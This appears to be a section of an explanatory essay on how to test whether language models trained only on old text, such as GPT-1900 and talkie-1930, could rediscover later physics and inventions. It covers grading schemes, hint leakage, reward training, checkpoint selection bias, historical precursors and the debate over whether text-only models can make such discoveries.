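$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ give the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury this is $5.0\times10^{-7}$ radians, and 415 orbits per century make 43 arcseconds. One matching number isn't enough, though. Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published a formula with the same result in 1898, based on a faulty argument. The model's theory should also predict something else correctly, such as how far starlight bends near the Sun.

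### Other discoveries to try

Some of Evans's examples also predate the model's cutoff. The training data for his 1989 model could include work on quantum computers, which physicists had described by the mid-1980s, and on behavioural economics, since Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published one of its founding papers in 1979. The web, blockchains and the transformer (the 2017 design behind most current language models) are safer choices. His 1600 model, by contrast, would have to derive Newton's laws without Kepler's laws of planetary motion or Galileo's work on falling bodies, both of which were available to Newton.

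Levine and colleagues suggest three later discoveries for talkie-1930 to attempt: Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Turing's result is a proof, so a mathematician can check it line by line. The grader would have to accept any equivalent answer, because Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion in 1936 by a different method. The general idea of a helicopter would not count, since inventors had been getting crude helicopters off the ground since 1907. Talkie would have to propose something closer to Sikorsky's design, with a small tail rotor to stop the body from spinning.

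### Recognising, completing and proposing

"Could a model have discovered this?" can mean at least three different things, and they differ enormously in difficulty. Take Einstein's light quanta. In 1905 he proposed that light of frequency $\nu$ delivers its energy in packets of size $h\nu$, where $h$ is Planck's constant. When light knocks electrons out of a metal, which is called the photoelectric effect, the fastest ones have energy

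$$E_{\max}=h\nu-W,$$

where $W$ is the energy an electron needs to escape. Brighter light therefore frees more electrons but doesn't make them faster, which was hard to explain if light was purely a wave.

| Grade | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The measurements and two explanations, one with packets and one with waves | Give the packet explanation the higher probability |
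| Completing | The measurements and part of the argument, ending "the energy must therefore arrive in" | Supply the missing idea |
| Proposing | The physics of its period, with nothing pointing to this effect | Notice the problem, suggest packets and derive the equation |

Evans had the middle grade in mind when he asked whether a model could "fill in the blanks given hints". How much credit it deserves depends on the hint. If a model produces the idea with probability $p_0$ from a neutral prompt and $p_h$ from a prompt with a hint, the hint was worth

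$$\log_2\frac{p_h}{p_0}\text{ bits}.$$

Suppose a hint raises a model's probability of reinventing a discovery from one in a million to one in ten. Going from one in a million to certainty takes 19.9 bits, and the hint supplied 16.6. Researchers should therefore also report the success rate without the hint. For a rate as low as one in a million, they could probably give only an upper limit.

Testing recognition can at least show whether a model finds the new idea reasonable, though it may look too easy to be worth doing. Modern models are unsuitable for this test, even with the names disguised. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival theories from three historical episodes and two invented ones, and asked which theory in each pair was the reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but only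 48% of the time when every identifier was renamed, which is about the same as guessing.

Relativity was an exception to the average. The model was right all 12 times when comparing it with Lorentz's older theory, even after the renaming, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ made relativity recognizable. On the other four episodes it was right only 17 times out of 48. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues likewise remove specialist terms and turn landmark discoveries into puzzles for modern models. That may work for discoveries without a famous formula, but testing whether a model can reinvent relativity requires one that wasn't trained on the theory.

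### GPT-1900's physics experiments

Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, seems to be the only sustained attempt so far to get a vintage model to reach later physics. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one version, which has 3.29 billion parameters. Hla trained it in four stages:

1. Pretraining on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.
2. Further pretraining on physics texts.
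3. Fine-tuning on physics examples.
4. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, on physics "contradictions".

A contradiction is an observation that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The card's examples are the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and blackbody radiation (the glow of hot objects). The model has to work out why the older physics fails.

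The last stage used a method called REINFORCE. The model writes an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ and receives a reward $R$. Training then moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer and $b$ is a baseline, often a running average of recent rewards. Answers that beat the baseline become more probable.

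This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. The card calls it an "earlier milestone" and recommends version 11 as the best performer. It doesn't explain the scale, identify the grader, or include sample answers, so readers can't assume that 0.58 is the share of problems solved. It also gives no score from before the reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell how much the rewards added. The card shows that Hla trained a small vintage model to attempt these problems, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to show that the model rediscovered anything.

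### Where the hints could come from

The choice of problems gives the model a hint that physicists in 1900 didn't have. They faced many puzzling measurements, most of which had ordinary explanations, and didn't know which few would overturn physics. Hla's model also gets rewards only on problems where the old physics fails, so it could learn to reject the old physics regardless of the observation.

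Training and test problems can share an answer, too. The idea that energy comes in packets explains both blackbody radiation and the photoelectric effect. If rewards on one problem made the model more likely to mention packets, it could repeat the idea on the other without new reasoning. The card doesn't describe the training problems, so their overlap with the test is unknown.

The wording of an observation can reveal even more. By 1902 Philipp Lenard had found that brighter light doesn't produce faster electrons, but nobody had yet shown that the electrons' maximum energy rises linearly with the light's frequency. Einstein predicted this, and Robert Millikan confirmed it about a decade later. A prompt that lists the linear relationship among the observations therefore gives the model Einstein's prediction as data. Hla has put the evaluation problems in a named dataset, so a historian of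 physics could check them for such wording.

Rewards can also pass modern knowledge to the model. If a grader marks answers from 0 to 5, each mark can carry up to $\log_2 6\approx2.6$ bits, so 10,000 marked answers can carry up to about 26,000 bits, while a sentence stating Einstein's idea takes perhaps 100. But like talkie's judge, a grader who knows modern physics can reinforce only ideas that the model already produces.

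Choosing the version with the best score also inflates the score. Hla saved this version at step 385 because its evaluation score peaked there. Suppose that 20 saved versions are equally good, with a true score of 0.50, and that chance moves each measured score by about 0.04. The highest measured score of the 20 would average about 0.57. Hla's collection *GPT-1900 Drafts* includes a version 12 of the contradiction training, so there were many opportunities for a lucky result. A fair score would come from new problems that weren't used to choose the model.

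The base model did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions that Luo and colleagues gave it, which is a reason for caution. The later physics training may have helped, but if such a model gives an answer that sounds like quantum theory, a hint is a more likely explanation than physical insight.

### Precursors already in print

Almost every discovery has precursors, and a vintage model may have read them. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the background to special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. Hendrik Lorentz rescued the ether by proposing that objects shrink in the direction in which they move through it. Lorentz and Einstein even shared an equation for the time measured by a moving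 observer,

$$t'=\frac{t-vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where $v$ is the observer's speed and $x$ is position. As Zahavy notes, Henri Poincaré regarded $t'$ as a "fictitious time", whereas Einstein took it to be time itself. A program that checked only for the equation would give a model credit for Einstein's discovery when it had reproduced Lorentz's.

The test still has value, since Einstein had precursors too, but a researcher has to find the nearest precursor in the training text and grade only the step beyond it. This is a problem for blackbody radiation because Max Planck introduced energy packets in 1900, and Hla pretrained a conversational GPT-1900 further on physics texts from before 1905. If the contradiction model was trained on the same texts, they may have included Planck's solution.

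Hla has also trained a sister model that could help measure the effect of precursors. According to the model card *gpt1905 d34*, the sister model has as many parameters as GPT-1900 and learned about Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory, but not about special relativity or the photon. If it did much better than GPT-1900 on problems about light and no better on unrelated physics, the precursors would probably be the reason. The sister model also trained on about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as GPT-1900, so the comparison isn't perfect.

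### Who picks out the right answer

A model that makes a thousand proposals may get one right by luck. If a modern physicist then picks it out, the physicist has done much of the work of discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that a model has difficulty picking out the correct proposal itself because undiscovered truths and plausible falsehoods are both absent from its training text. The paper finds that models make more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appear only once. Earlier theory links the same property to making things up, so a model that proposes more good ideas may well propose more bad ones too.

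Graders can also read too much into a vague answer. GPT-1900's training text presumably covers Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles. If the model wrote that "light consists of minute bodies", a modern grader might mistake this for the idea of the photon. The answer should get credit for light quanta only if it connects the energy of each particle to the light's frequency.

The model should have to choose one proposal before anyone marks it, so that the grader doesn't make the selection. The researcher should also fix the marking scheme in advance and mix the model's answers with wrong ones written in the same style. If the grader often passes the wrong answers, the model's score is unreliable.

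### Can a language model do this at all?

Zahavy argues that current language models can't rediscover Einstein's equivalence principle, whatever they have read. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, so Newton's theory left almost no errors for a model to learn from. He thinks Einstein reached the principle by imagining the physical sensation of falling, which a model trained on text cannot do.

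Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Planck did not need to imagine sensations to introduce energy packets. They also relay two other objections. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction. But Feynman started from quantum field theory, which a 1911 model would not have had. Farmer suggests that some discoveries consist of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which does not require a body. The equivalence principle may be one of these, and Farmer's objection seems the better of the two.

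Balani and Panda are still pessimistic. They think that a system gives up a basic assumption only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, and that a language model with fixed parameters faces none. Their main example, Planck's introduction of energy packets, is weak. In October 1900, Planck found a formula that fitted new infrared measurements, and two months later he introduced packets to justify it. Balani and Panda instead describe him as reacting to classical physics' prediction of infinite energy, with no data that pointed to packets. That prediction became a prominent problem only some years later. Even Zahavy thinks machines are good at fitting formulas to data, which was Planck's first step.

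None of these arguments rests on an experiment with a vintage model. A clean success by a text-only model with a cutoff before 1907 would refute Zahavy's claim, but a failure would hardly support it, because even the largest vintage models are very small by current standards.

A positive control would make failures more informative. The researcher trains a second model of the same size on text that includes the discovery, such as text published up to 1925, and gives it the same prompts. If the second model can't explain the photoelectric effect either, the task is too hard for models of that size and the vintage model's failure is uninformative. If it succeeds, the vintage model was at least large enough to express the answer.

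Easier discoveries would also help. Church and Turing solved the same problem independently within months, and engineers in several countries developed radar in the 1930s. When several people reach an idea at about the same time, what they had all read probably made it easier to find. A researcher could use such cases to rank discoveries by difficulty and see how far up the list models of different sizes get.

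The test also needs problems where the old theory was right. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. A model that explains N-rays with a new theory is biased toward overturning old ones. To avoid picking the problems with hindsight, a researcher could take every unexplained result from a review article of the period and present them all to the model in the same way.

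ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, has explored testing models on invented rules instead of historical discoveries. The testers keep the rules hidden, and a model tries to uncover them by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. No model can have read the answer, so researchers can use the most capable systems available. But the testers also decide which instruments exist and which rules can be found with them, whereas Einstein had to work out that the existing theory of gravity had a problem at all.
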